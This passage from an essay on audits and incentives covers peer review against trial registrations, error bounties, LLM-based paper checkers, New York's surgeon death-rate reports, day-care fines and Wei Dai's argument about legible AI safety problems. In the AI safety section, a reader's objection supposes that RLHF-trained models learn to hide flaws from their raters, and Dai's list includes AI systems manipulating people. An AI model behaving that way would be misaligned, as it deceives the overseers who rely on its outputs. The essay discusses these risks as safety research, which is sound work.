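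Peer reviewers, who assess papers before publication, could check a trial against its registration, but they often don't. In a 2013 survey, *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process*, only a third of the 676 people who had recently reviewed a trial had looked at its registration. The main failure was not looking, since 89% of those who found a discrepancy mentioned it in their comments.

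Giving reviewers the registration details doesn't seem to be enough. One experiment did this and found no effect, according to *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications*. *Discrepancy review* (2022) instead gave one reviewer the job of comparing the registration with the manuscript. Authors dealt with most of the comments on the 21 manuscripts. The study tested only whether the idea was practical and had no comparison group, but assigning the job seems more promising than hoping that a busy reviewer will follow a link to the registration.

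### Paying reviewers to find errors

Even a paper that follows its plan exactly can contain mistakes, and people often find them by luck. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, a doctoral student in economics, tried to reproduce an influential paper on government debt for a class assignment. He found that its authors had accidentally left 5 of 20 countries out of a key calculation. They admitted the error but stood by their overall conclusion.

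Malte Elson, a psychologist at the University of Bern, thinks science shouldn't depend on such coincidences. In February 2024 he and his colleagues launched ERROR, a programme that pays reviewers to check highly cited papers, mostly in psychology. They copied the idea from software companies, which pay hackers to report security flaws. Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* describes the terms:

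- A reviewer receives up to 1,000 Swiss francs per paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that rises with the seriousness of the errors.
- The paper's authors receive 250 francs for cooperating, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

The programme had 250,000 francs for four years and planned to check 100 papers. Its first review, published in May 2024, covered a 2018 paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel. The reviewer, Russell Poldrack, found only minor errors. Wessel then ran a simulation that suggested a 96% chance that at least one error remained in his data. According to ERROR (2025), most published research probably contains at least some errors.

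ERROR checks a paper only if its authors agree, partly because they usually hold the data. By August 2024 it had selected 134 papers and received consent for only 17. Most of the other authors didn't answer. Some had lost the data or said they couldn't legally share it.

The payments give authors little reason to accept. Suppose an author thinks there is a 5% chance that a reviewer will find a serious error. The expected payment is 250 + 0.95 × 250, or about 488 francs. If exposure would cost the author more than 9,750 francs in lost reputation and future grants, they are better off ignoring the email. Authors with the most to fear have the strongest reason to refuse, so the papers ERROR checks are probably better than average. As under the old system in Gujarat, the people under review can avoid a check they don't like.

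Elson wants research funders to pay for such checks. A funder could go further and make access to the data a condition of its grants, which would take away the authors' veto. Reviewers are also hard to find, because the people with the right skills are often doctoral students or junior researchers, and criticising someone who may later decide on their job application can be risky.

Prizes might make scientists less reluctant to admit mistakes. In August 2026 the Center for Scientific Integrity (2026) announced the first winners of its Ctrl-Z Award, which goes to scientists who retract their own flawed work. One winner had found the errors as a doctoral student. The award is similar to Dai's proposal to give more status to people who take risks seriously, but one prize is small compared with the rewards for publishing exciting results.

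### Automated checks

Software can check published papers without anyone's consent, and it has no career that criticism could damage. Simple programs can already check whether the numbers in a table agree with each other. An abstract from the Peer Review Congress describes one that examined 578,132 statistical tests in economics journals. In a test sample, only 1.2% of the errors it reported were false alarms. The program found that 15% of articles had at least one reporting error in their main tables that changed whether a result was statistically significant.

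Language models can look for a much wider range of mistakes. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used GPT-5 to check 2,500 published papers from leading AI conferences and a journal. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. Most were minor, and more than half were in the mathematics. The researchers checked 316 of these flags by hand and confirmed 263, so 17% were false alarms. To find out how much the checker missed, they planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and it found 60% of them.

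Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and gave the copies to twelve AI reviewers. One was their own system, Skepthical, which combines several models with tools for checking calculations and citations. The table compares Skepthical with GPT-5.5 working alone from detailed instructions, and with the 2025 checker.

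| Checker | Papers | Planted errors found | False alarms, as a share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Bianchi and colleagues) | AI | 60% | 17% |
| Skepthical | Astrophysics | 71% | 3% |
| Skepthical | Machine learning | 77% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Astrophysics | 61% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Machine learning | 81% | 13% |

The two studies' false-alarm rates aren't directly comparable. Bianchi and colleagues judged the flags themselves, whereas Zubeldia and colleagues relied mainly on other AI models and counted a flag as false only if it was clearly wrong. The systems in the 2026 test performed worst on mathematics. Across the leading systems, 30% of the mathematical flags on astrophysics papers were false, as were 67% of those on machine-learning papers. A journal would therefore still need an expert to check the mathematical flags, and experts are hardest to find for this kind of checking.

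The test also gave a reason to make checks compulsory. Claude Code, an AI agent, could download the papers an article cited but never did, and it found 27% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics. Skepthical, which has to read the cited papers, found 47%. The requirement made no clear difference in machine learning, where the models seemed to have learned the literature already.

Any of these checkers might miss a researcher who measured 20 outcomes and reported only the best one, because every number in that paper can be correct. To find the flaw, a checker also has to read the original registration, and neither study tested that. Software could probably compare papers with their registrations with far less work than the COMPare team needed, but editors could still decline to print the discrepancies.

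## Surgeons' death rates and the problems reviewers cannot see

Someone who compares a paper with its registration can read both in full, but most reviewers see only part of what matters, and the people under review often know which part. Village officials in Indonesia stole less when they expected an audit of their road, but they also gave more jobs to relatives, which the auditors didn't check. When New York State began to publish the death rates of heart surgeons' patients, a surgeon could lower the rate by operating better or by turning away the patients most likely to die.

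### Why a reward for one task can harm another

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained why many employers pay a fixed wage even though bonuses ought to make people work harder. Most jobs include several tasks, and employers can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a plan to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Teachers would spend more time on basic skills and could neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests don't cover. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina went further and gave pupils the answers to a state test.

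An example simpler than their model applies this to unreliable altruists. A teacher has 10 hours a week to divide between tested skills and curiosity. Neither is much use without the other, so the pupils' benefit is the product of the hours spent on each. As in the hidden bet, the teacher values each unit of that benefit at *a* units of their own. The school pays a bonus of *b* for each hour spent on tested skills. The teacher then does best by spending 5 + *b*/(2*a*) hours on them, up to the maximum of 10.

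| Bonus per hour | Teacher with *a* = 1: tested hours, benefit | Teacher with *a* = 0.1: tested hours, benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 25 | 5, 25 |
| 0.5 | 5.25, 24.9 | 7.5, 18.75 |
| 1 | 5.5, 24.75 | 10, 0 |

Without a bonus, the teacher who cares only a little does as well as the one who cares a lot, because dividing the time properly requires no sacrifice. A bonus makes it a sacrifice, and at a bonus of 1 the more altruistic teacher hardly changes anything, while the less altruistic one stops teaching curiosity altogether.

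Holmstrom and Milgrom's own result is more extreme, because the worker in their model doesn't mind which task to do. Even the smallest bonus for the measured task then draws all the effort away from the unmeasured one. If the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage.

This depends on people being willing to do some work without a bonus. If a teacher would otherwise do nothing, paying for test scores at least gets pupils taught some basic skills. The example also fixes the working week at 10 hours, so it leaves out any extra work a bonus might encourage.

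An employer can sometimes avoid the problem by dividing the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong rewards, and the other tasks to someone else. In heart surgery, this might mean that the surgeon whose death rate the state publishes doesn't decide who gets an operation.

### How New York compared its surgeons

In 1989 New York became the first American state to require public reporting of heart surgery results, after state data revealed large differences in performance (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026, *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*). Events at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England also made a strong case against leaving surgeons to police themselves. Concerns about the number of children dying after heart surgery there went unaddressed for years, and the later inquiry called for hospitals to publish results for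 individual consultants.

New York's reports covered coronary bypass surgery, in which surgeons route blood around blocked arteries. The state began releasing hospitals' death rates in December 1990 and individual surgeons' rates in 1992.

A raw death rate would be unfair to surgeons who take difficult cases, so the state adjusts for risk. It uses a statistical model to estimate each patient's chance of dying, based on characteristics such as age and other illnesses. The average estimate for a surgeon's patients is the surgeon's expected death rate. The state divides the actual rate by the expected rate and multiplies the result by the statewide average. If 4% of a surgeon's patients die, the expected rate is 5% and the statewide average is 3%, the adjusted rate is 4/5 × 3%, or 2.4%. *Association Between Cardiac Surgeons’ Number of Years in Practice and Surgical Outcomes*, which uses the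 state's figures for 2014 to 2016, notes that they count deaths from any cause within 30 days of surgery, or during the hospital stay if longer.

In January 1997 the trade publication Cost Management for Cardiac Care reported in *NY hospitals offer benchmark for CABG* that the risk-adjusted death rate had fallen by more than 40% in five years.

Some of this was probably a real improvement in who was operating. Hannan, Kumar and colleagues (1995), in *The Decline in Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Surgery Mortality in New York*, studied all 57,187 patients who had only a bypass operation between 1989 and 1992. Risk-adjusted death rates fell by 60% among patients of surgeons who did 50 or fewer operations a year, and by 34% among patients of the busiest surgeons. Part of the larger fall occurred because surgeons with few operations and high death rates left, and newcomers did much better.

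But death rates also fell in Massachusetts, which had no public reporting. Ghali, Ash and colleagues (1997), in *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery*, found that the risk-adjusted rate there fell by 42% between 1990 and 1994. So publication may have contributed much less to New York's improvement than the headline figure suggests.

### Choosing healthier patients

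Surgeons usually know more about a patient than the state's model includes. The model may include whether a patient has diabetes but not how severe it is. Suppose it predicts a 4% risk of death for every diabetic patient, when the true risk is 2% for mild cases and 6% for severe ones. If two surgeons are equally skilled, but one accepts only mild cases and the other only severe ones, the first will have half the death rate the model predicts and the second will have one and a half times that rate.

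*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives two further reasons for surgeons to avoid sick patients, which would apply even if the model were accurate on average. First, good and bad surgeons get similar results with healthy patients, so a bad surgeon can escape notice by treating only those. Second, sick patients' results are harder to predict and depend more on luck, so surgeons who fear for their reputation may not want to take the risk. Even a surgeon with a true death rate of 3% has about an 8% chance of losing at least six of the next 100 patients, which would be at least double that rate.

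Surgeons who turn away very sick patients can improve their published death rates while more people die. Suppose 100 fairly healthy patients and 100 very sick ones need surgery. With surgery, 2% of the healthy patients and 10% of the sick ones die. Without it, 20% of the sick ones die. If surgeons operate on everyone, 12 of the 200 patients die, or 6%. If they refuse half of the sick patients, 7 of the 150 they operate on die, or 4.7%, but 10 of the 50 they refused also die, so total deaths rise from 12 to 17. Good risk adjustment would expose this, but only if the model's data distinguish the sick patients from the healthier ones.

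To avoid being misled in this way, Dranove and colleagues followed all elderly Medicare patients who had a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. (Medicare is the American public insurance programme for older people.) A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals can't easily choose which of these patients to treat. The researchers compared changes between 1987 and 1994 in New York and Pennsylvania, which both published death rates, with changes in other states. They judged how sick patients had been before the heart attack mainly from their hospital costs in the previous year.

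After publication began, bypass patients in the two states were about 4% to 5% less sick by this measure than expected from the trend elsewhere, although heart attack patients as a whole did not become healthier. The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%, but all the extra operations went to patients who hadn't been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients also became less likely to receive angioplasty, a less invasive way to open an artery, and both sicker and healthier patients waited longer for treatment.

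Sicker patients became about two percentage points more likely to return to hospital with heart failure, from a base of 9.4%, and had more repeat heart attacks. Their death rate rose by 0.8 percentage points in one version of the analysis but showed no clear change in another. Healthier patients benefited slightly, and hospital spending rose by about 3% to 4%. When the researchers looked only at people who had bypass surgery, as earlier studies had done, the one-year death rate appeared to fall by about one percentage point. They attribute that apparent improvement to healthier patients being chosen for surgery.

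Doctors' accounts support this explanation. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the reports had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

### Better measures and later evidence

The study does not show that publishing death rates always does harm. Previous hospital costs are a crude measure of illness, and something else could have changed in New York and Pennsylvania at the same time. When the researchers compared those states only with nearby ones, the increase in spending was no longer statistically significant, although the harm to sicker patients remained. They also found a benefit in that severely ill heart attack patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may have treated them better.

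Dranove and colleagues observed at most the first four years of the reports. Over a longer period, more weak surgeons might leave and others might improve their skills, and these gains could outweigh the early harm.

They suggest reporting results for everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has an operation. If a hospital refused to operate on a heart attack patient who then died, the death would still count in its figures. California and Wisconsin did something like this with less detailed data. The researchers found no consistent sign of patient selection there, and heart failure among heart attack patients fell by 0.6 percentage points compared with other states. These results are encouraging, but two states are weak evidence.

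Keeping the figures private would probably remove much of the benefit along with the harm. The Healthcare Economist blog post *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality report cards* (2012) concludes from two studies that only public report cards affect quality and surgeons' choice of patients.

Later research is also mixed. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support* found that patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts suddenly can't pump enough blood, were less likely to receive a mechanical pump and more likely to die in hospital if they were in states with public reporting. But the difference in deaths was not significant among patients whose shock followed a heart attack. A systematic review, *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, includes a study of Cleveland, where deaths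 fell no faster than in the rest of the state even though hospitals published death rates for several illnesses.

In their 2026 review, Leivaditis and colleagues conclude that publication has modestly improved some results but can also make surgeons avoid high-risk patients and new techniques. They did not formally grade the quality of the studies, so the review is more a summary of expert opinion than a measurement, but their conclusion still seems fair. The early reports probably removed some bad surgeons and probably also kept some very sick patients from getting operations they needed.

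### Dai's argument about AI safety

New York's reports left out patients whom surgeons had turned away, but a better report could include them. Dangers are harder to deal with when neither the reviewers nor the people under review recognise them. Wei Dai discussed this problem in a November 2025 post about AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm.

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai called a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. A problem is illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. His argument has four premises:

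1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or allow others to, while a problem they understand remains unsolved.
2. They may well deploy it despite serious problems they don't understand.
3. Some of the problems they don't understand could be catastrophic.
4. Solving the problems they do understand therefore brings deployment forward, and leaves less time for the others.

He concluded that, for someone trying to prevent a catastrophe, work on highly legible problems has low or negative expected value. Suppose the legible problems will take five years to solve and an illegible one will take eight. Leaders will deploy once the legible problems are solved, three years before the illegible one is. If extra researchers help solve the legible problems in three years, leaders will deploy five years before the illegible one is solved. But if somebody explains the illegible problem to them before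 they deploy, they will wait the full eight years.

This is why Dai thinks that making a problem legible is almost as good as solving it. Once leaders understand the danger, they have a reason to wait and to pay for research. A researcher who works directly on an obscure problem may well fail to solve it, and even one who succeeds may struggle to get anyone to use the solution. Dai also concludes that once researchers have made a problem legible while others remain obscure, further work on it may begin to do harm, so they should move on.

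The argument is strongest for problems that a company must solve before it can sell its product. The company already has a reason to pay for that work, so an outsider who helps mostly saves it time. The argument is much weaker for problems that leaders understand but would not delay a release to solve.

### Would leaders wait?

Many readers thought leaders would deploy AI systems anyway. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies to deploy a system even if someone had clearly shown them a 20% chance of catastrophe. On this view, the main obstacle is how much risk leaders will accept, and understanding more problems wouldn't change that.

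Dai replied that the argument still applies if "legible" problems are replaced with problems likely to delay deployment. The argument then holds, but its conclusion is narrower, because if few problems delay deployment, little safety research brings it forward. The objection also weakens Dai's positive proposal, since explaining an obscure danger to leaders gains little time if they are willing to ignore dangers they understand. Both the argument and the proposal therefore depend heavily on how far AI companies' own review procedures would make them wait.

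Other readers defended work on legible problems. Dai had often said he wanted more philosophers to work on AI safety, but he wrote the post after feeling strangely unhappy that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic. One reader replied that Anthropic would not slow down even if its model specification, the document that sets out how its AI should behave, were poor. Without Carlsmith's work, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon, with a worse specification. This reader also thought that safety research may be most useful just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can test their ideas on real systems, and that the problems will probably be legible by then.

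Solving an easy problem can also be a step towards solving a harder one. Dai attributes a version of this argument to Paul Christiano. Researchers might need to learn how to make current models follow instructions before they can do the same for much more capable ones. Dai would still ask whether some more obscure problems would be safer and more valuable to work on.

The researcher John Wentworth agreed with much of Dai's conclusion but worried less about false confidence than about solutions to legible problems that make the obscure ones worse. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Such a model might learn to hide a flaw from its raters instead of correcting it, much as a surgeon can improve a score without improving care.

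Another reader doubted that Dai and mainstream safety researchers disagreed about the principle. Many of those researchers think that ordinary technical problems are still illegible to executives and politicians, and that they are preparing solutions for when leaders notice. If so, the dispute is about which problems leaders already understand and which they will come to understand in time. Legibility depends on the audience, and Dai himself said he had simplified a spectrum into two categories.

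A sceptic also suggested that some problems may be obscure because they don't matter much, in which case Dai's advice could draw talented people away from urgent work. This is a reasonable worry, because people could claim that almost any neglected idea is an important problem that others can't see. Somebody still has to give reasons to think the danger is real, which is a large part of making it legible.

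### The problems Dai tried to make legible

At first Dai avoided giving examples of illegible problems, because he expected most readers to misunderstand them or dismiss them as unreal. After several people asked, he listed many of his own attempts in *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*, also in November 2025. They include the following:

- AI could give people enormous power, which might corrupt their values or reveal what those values had been all along.
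- AI systems could manipulate people, deliberately or by accident.
- Advanced AI systems may coordinate so well that a few groups end up with most resources and power.
- Human morality may be largely a product of competition for status, so an AI that faithfully carried out people's moral views could do terrible things.
- AI systems may be much worse at philosophy than at other tasks, which would make them poor guides to such questions.

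Dai wrote that some of the problems on his list had become more legible over the years, but that it was hard not to feel "some hopelessness" about explaining all of them to the people who need to know. He hoped that future AI advisers might explain them better, but noted that this would require AI to be good at philosophy, and making it so is one of the neglected problems on the list.

He ended with a different approach, which came from a discussion with a reader. One could persuade leaders that there are probably important problems which neither they nor their advisers can see, instead of explaining each problem. Leaders would then know, without having to follow a difficult philosophical argument, that solving every visible problem isn't enough to make deployment safe. But with only a general warning, they would have no obvious point at which to stop waiting, and a company under pressure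 from competitors could easily agree with the warning and carry on.

### When reviewers should see less

Prat (2005) argues in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* that showing reviewers more can backfire when the people under review want to look competent. He finds that letting reviewers see the results of a decision generally helps, but letting them see the decision itself can lead the people making it to ignore what they know.

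Suppose a board hires an adviser to judge whether a company is sound or failing, and the two are equally likely. Half the advisers are good and half are bad, but they don't know which they are. Good advisers always recognise a failing company but can only guess about a sound one, while bad advisers always guess. An adviser whose private evidence points to failure is therefore more likely to be good.

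If the board learns only whether the advice was right, advisers do best by following their evidence, and they are right 5/8 of the time. Now suppose the board also sees what they recommended, and at first expects them to be honest. Its estimate of the chance that the adviser is good becomes:

| Company turns out to be | Adviser said "failing" | Adviser said "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| Failing | 2/3 | 0 |
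| Sound | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Saying "failing" never makes an adviser look worse than saying "sound" and sometimes makes them look much better, so every adviser wants to say it, whatever the evidence. Once they ignore their evidence, they are right only half the time. The board also learns nothing about which advisers are good, because they all say the same thing.

The result depends on one answer making an adviser look much better than the other. If good advisers could also recognise a sound company at least three times in four, advisers would still be honest when their advice was disclosed, and the board would learn more by seeing it. Prat's argument therefore supports secrecy only in certain cases, and a board may not know whether its own is one of them.

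Keeping the secret is also difficult, because once the adviser has decided, looking at the recommendation always helps the board judge the adviser. To get honest advice, the board has to commit in advance not to look.

People may also pander to what a reviewer already believes. Prat describes a model by the economist Canice Prendergast in which a worker has some idea of what the boss thinks and slants their report to match. The boss may do better by paying the worker the same amount whatever they report, which makes the worker less diligent but more honest. A founder who needs a review panel's approval has a similar reason to present the plan they expect the panel to like.

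Courts and governments have used similar reasoning. In the 1974 case over Richard Nixon's tapes, the US Supreme Court accepted that people who expect publicity "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances". Sweden has one of the strongest freedom of information laws, but its citizens have no right to information about a public decision until the government has carried it out. Prat thinks such delays make sense, because people are less tempted to give advice that only sounds impressive when others will judge the advice together with its results.

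None of this justifies FTX's secrecy about its customers' deposits. Prat's model concerns people's judgment, whereas an auditor could check where the money was. An organisation can keep early discussions private and still let outsiders inspect its accounts. Publishing results isn't always safe either, because surgeons, unlike the adviser in Prat's model, can refuse difficult cases.

A delay is also much less useful for plans whose results may take decades to appear, because reviewers have to judge such a plan long before they can see whether it worked. Prat finds that people are most tempted to say what looks clever when others can see their decisions but not the consequences.

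## Day-care fines and the objection that checks make people worse

The surgeons who turned away very sick patients may have cared about patients as much as ever but responded to a bad measure. Critics of Hume's knave principle think the harm goes deeper, because fines, rewards and surveillance weaken people's wish to do right, and people whom the rules treat as knaves start to behave like knaves. Economists call this crowding out.

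In December 2001, Boston's fire commissioner replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days. Ten times as many firefighters called in sick that Christmas and New Year's Day as the year before. The commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses, and the next year they took 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432. The firefighters may have been protesting, or come to see the 15 days as an allowance to use up. The economist Samuel Bowles, who describes the case in *Machiavelli's Mistake*, thinks a heavier penalty would have stopped the false sick calls, but he doubts that penalties could produce bravery or professional care, which are much harder to measure.

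This is why the objection matters most for conduct that nobody can inspect. In the hidden bet, someone who values the world's gains and losses at 70% of their own (*a* = 0.7) refuses without any penalty. Suppose officials introduce an expected penalty (*pF*) of 3, and the person resents it so much that *a* falls to 0.4. Deterring them would now take an expected penalty above 4 (10 − 15 × 0.4), so they take the bet. Officials can't easily make up for this with a heavier penalty when outsiders rarely detect the flaw.

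### A fine for late parents

The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which tracked late pick-ups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more, at a time when a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The owners added the fines to the monthly bill, and the teachers who stayed late got none of the money. Twelve weeks later, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

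| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine | First 4 weeks of the fine | Next 8 weeks of the fine | 4 weeks after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled at the centres with the fine, and it stayed high after the fine ended. Most parents still came on time. Each centre had about 34 children and roughly 170 pick-ups a week, and the share of late pick-ups rose from about 5% to 11%.

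### Why lateness rose

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. One is that parents had seen a teacher's staying late as a kindness they shouldn't abuse. Once they had to pay, they saw it as a service and felt free to buy as much as they wanted. This doesn't explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, so Gneezy and Rustichini had to add another norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity".

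The other explanation is that the fine changed what parents expected the owner to do, without changing their morals. Their contract didn't mention lateness, so they had to guess what would happen if they were late too often. Suppose coming late is worth 20 shekels to a parent, but the parent thinks there is a 1% chance that the owner will expel the child, which would cost the parent 3,000 shekels. The expected cost is 30 shekels, so the parent comes on time. When the owner announces a fine of 10 shekels, the parent concludes that nothing worse will happen and starts coming late. If the owner later drops the fine, the parent still doesn't fear expulsion and keeps coming late.

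Parents may also have learned that lateness was common, because the notice said "some parents have been coming late". One more late parent causes little extra trouble if a teacher has to stay anyway.

Gneezy and Rustichini say their data can't settle which explanation is right, but the answer matters to anyone designing a check. If parents lost a sense of duty, the centres lost a motive they might need in matters that no fine covers. If parents only stopped fearing expulsion, then the most famous example of crowding out isn't an example of it, and the owners could have avoided the problem by keeping expulsion as a possible penalty.

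### Doubts, a second study and a French town

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein was sceptical of the whole experiment in *Discussion of 'Behavioral Economics'* (2005). In extracts that Econlib published, he complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' records for accuracy and that he couldn't get permission to talk to the teachers.

*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment at ten centres, this time recording each family's behaviour. The managers agreed to let Rubinstein call them. Lateness rose again under a 10-shekel fine and rose further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families who had already been late most often. The fine is therefore less likely to have mainly corrupted the most conscientious parents, though families who are often late may also have the most use for extra time.

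Online surveys give the opposite result. People who imagine themselves as parents at such a centre say a fine would reduce their lateness and that they would return to their old habits once it ended. They also report little change in their social motives. But people often mispredict behaviour, as the public did in the lost-wallet study, so the surveys are weaker evidence than records of what parents did.

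A fine did reduce lateness in Asnières-sur-Seine, a French town that began charging late parents at its 32 children's centres in January 2013. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, estimate that late pick-ups fell by about 40%, from 159 a month to 96. The town had spent a year designing the fine with a working group that included parents and staff. It told families that lateness was unfair to the staff, and it charged between €1 and €10 per quarter of an hour, depending on income. A couple who both earned the minimum wage paid €12 for an hour's delay, more than either earned in an hour. The town also warned that it might exclude children whose parents kept coming late, but it did not specify exactly when it would do so.

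As in Gujarat, all these changes were made at the same time, so it isn't clear which of them worked. The town also had no comparison group, and only 11 centres had complete records for 2012. Lateness at those centres fell by 42% overall between the first five months of 2012 and the same months of 2013, but it rose at three of them. The safest conclusion is that a fine doesn't necessarily increase lateness.

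### Frey's argument against constitutions for knaves

In *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues*, the Swiss economist Bruno Frey (1997) applied the idea to political systems. He accepts that a constitution must be strict enough to deter exploitation, but thinks it should also convey trust in citizens and politicians, because laws that assume the worst about them can destroy their goodwill towards the state.

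A later paper, *Trusting Constitutions* (Frey, Stutzer and Benz, 2001), explains how this might happen. People who feel controlled stop relying on their own reasons for behaving well, since the outside pressure already gives them one. They may also feel that nobody recognises their good motives, and so care less about living up to them. The damage can spread to areas that the rules don't cover. But people who help make a decision may become more willing to follow it.

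Frey would therefore rely less on the usual constraints, such as a second chamber and the separation of powers, and more on direct democracy. Citizens could overturn laws in referendums and propose new ones through popular initiatives.

His main evidence is from Swiss tax records for 1965, 1970 and 1978. In the cantons with the most direct democracy, the share of income people concealed was 7.7 percentage points below the average for all cantons, after adjusting for other differences. In the cantons with the least, it was about four points above. Neither the chance of an audit nor the size of the fine had a statistically significant effect.

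These results are suggestive, but cantons with public-spirited citizens may be more likely to adopt direct democracy. The results also concern taxpayers' honesty rather than politicians'. Frey's proposal doesn't require much trust in politicians, since a referendum is an outside check: the voters who can overturn a law don't answer to the legislators who passed it.

### How much damage would make trust better?

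Some defenders of the knave principle argue, against Frey, that politics makes people knaves under any constitution, so we should compare constrained politicians with unconstrained ones who face the same temptations, not with the people they were before they took office. Firm rules might even improve character, since someone who has to act honestly for years may come to do so out of habit. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks politicians would stay virtuous if we trusted them. But like Frey's argument, it depends on how rules change motives, and nobody seems to have measured that in politicians.

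In *Trusting individuals versus trusting institutions*, Goodin (2000) treats the disagreement as a question of degree. He agrees with Hume that enforcement makes people keep more contracts, provided it doesn't make good people worse. He then models how much it would have to demoralise good people before simple trust worked better.

A simpler calculation gives a rough answer. Suppose 80% of people keep contracts out of decency and the rest break them. Enforcement deters half of those who lack this decency, but it also demoralises some decent people, who then lose theirs. If it demoralises a quarter of the decent people, 60% of the population still keep contracts out of decency and half of the other 40% keep them out of fear, so the total is still 80%. Enforcement therefore helps only if it demoralises less than a quarter of the decent people. The table gives this limit for other cases.

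| Share of people without decency whom enforcement deters | Limit if 60% start out decent | Limit if 80% start out decent | Limit if 90% start out decent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 3% | 1% |
| 50% | 67% | 25% | 11% |
| 80% | no limit | no limit | 44% |

When enforcement is effective, trust alone does better only if enforcement does enormous damage to people's motives. This favours Hume in cases like customers' deposits, which an auditor can count. When enforcement rarely deters anyone, as with many hidden flaws, even a small loss of decency makes it harmful. But weak enforcement may not cause that loss. In a laboratory experiment, Bohnet and Frey found that people kept contracts when enforcement was weak or strong, but not when it was in between. Trustworthiness rose under weak enforcement and fell under medium enforcement.

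Researchers also disagree about how common crowding out is. Frey and a colleague surveyed the field and found compelling evidence both that outside incentives can weaken people's motives and that they can strengthen them. The economists Esteves-Sorenson and Broce questioned part of this evidence in a 2022 paper that included a field test of whether pay makes people perform worse at tasks they enjoy. Their criticism matters less for checks on honesty than for bonuses, since enjoyment is rarely the reason people don't steal.

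Bowles argues that we can't do without virtue just by making incentives stronger. In a sale, for example, the seller has a reason to overstate the lowest price they would accept, and the buyer has a reason to understate the most they would pay, so they miss some deals that would benefit them both. A scheme of payments can make it in each person's interest to be honest, but some people would then do better by refusing to take part, so somebody would have to force them.

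### Choosing good people first

The philosopher Philip Pettit tries to avoid choosing between trust and harsh controls. Tena-Sánchez (2011), in *Exploring Mechanisms of Institutional Design wich Promote Compliance*, sets out Pettit's view that most people are fairly willing to follow the rules but can be corrupted. Most library users, for instance, never think of stealing a book. Heavy penalties can make them start to weigh the risks and benefits of stealing, or lead them to think that everyone else is cheating. Harsh penalties may also discourage decent people from taking a job, while very large rewards attract the greedy.

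Pettit's alternative has three steps:

1. Before using penalties, exclude unsuitable people and remove temptations. Courts, for example, let both sides reject jurors who have an interest in the case.
2. Use mild penalties and rewards that don't imply bad character, and preferably ones that give people a good reputation to live up to.
3. Keep tougher penalties for people who repeatedly break the rules, and increase them step by step. In a scheme by Ayres and Braithwaite that Pettit draws on, a regulator starts by persuading a company and can eventually take away its licence.

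Selecting good people would be an attractive alternative to checks if we could recognise them. Suppose 60% of candidates for a board are reliable, and a test of character passes 90% of them but also half of the others. Then 73% of the people who pass are reliable. A board of five would be entirely reliable about 21% of the time, compared with 8% without the test. The improvement is worthwhile, but about four boards in five would still have at least one unreliable member. The share of entirely reliable boards would probably be lower in practice, because unreliable altruists are good at looking altruistic.

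A record of choices that required sacrifice, such as having handed back power on time, would be better evidence than an interview. A still easier method might be to copy jury selection, where a judge can exclude a juror who is related to the defendant without deciding whether the juror is honest. The backchecks in Gujarat were similar, because the colleges that did them could never become auditors of the plants they visited.

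The third step is harder to apply to hidden bets. A regulator can respond gradually to a factory that pollutes every week, but a gambler may ruin thousands of people with the first bet that anyone notices. For harm on that scale, Pettit's first step, removing the temptation beforehand, would be safer.

### Which checks leave good motives intact

Bowles (2008), in *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"*, reviewed 41 experiments, most of them short games between anonymous players. He found that incentives usually weakened ethical motives but in a few cases strengthened them. He thinks much depends on what people infer about whoever imposed the check.

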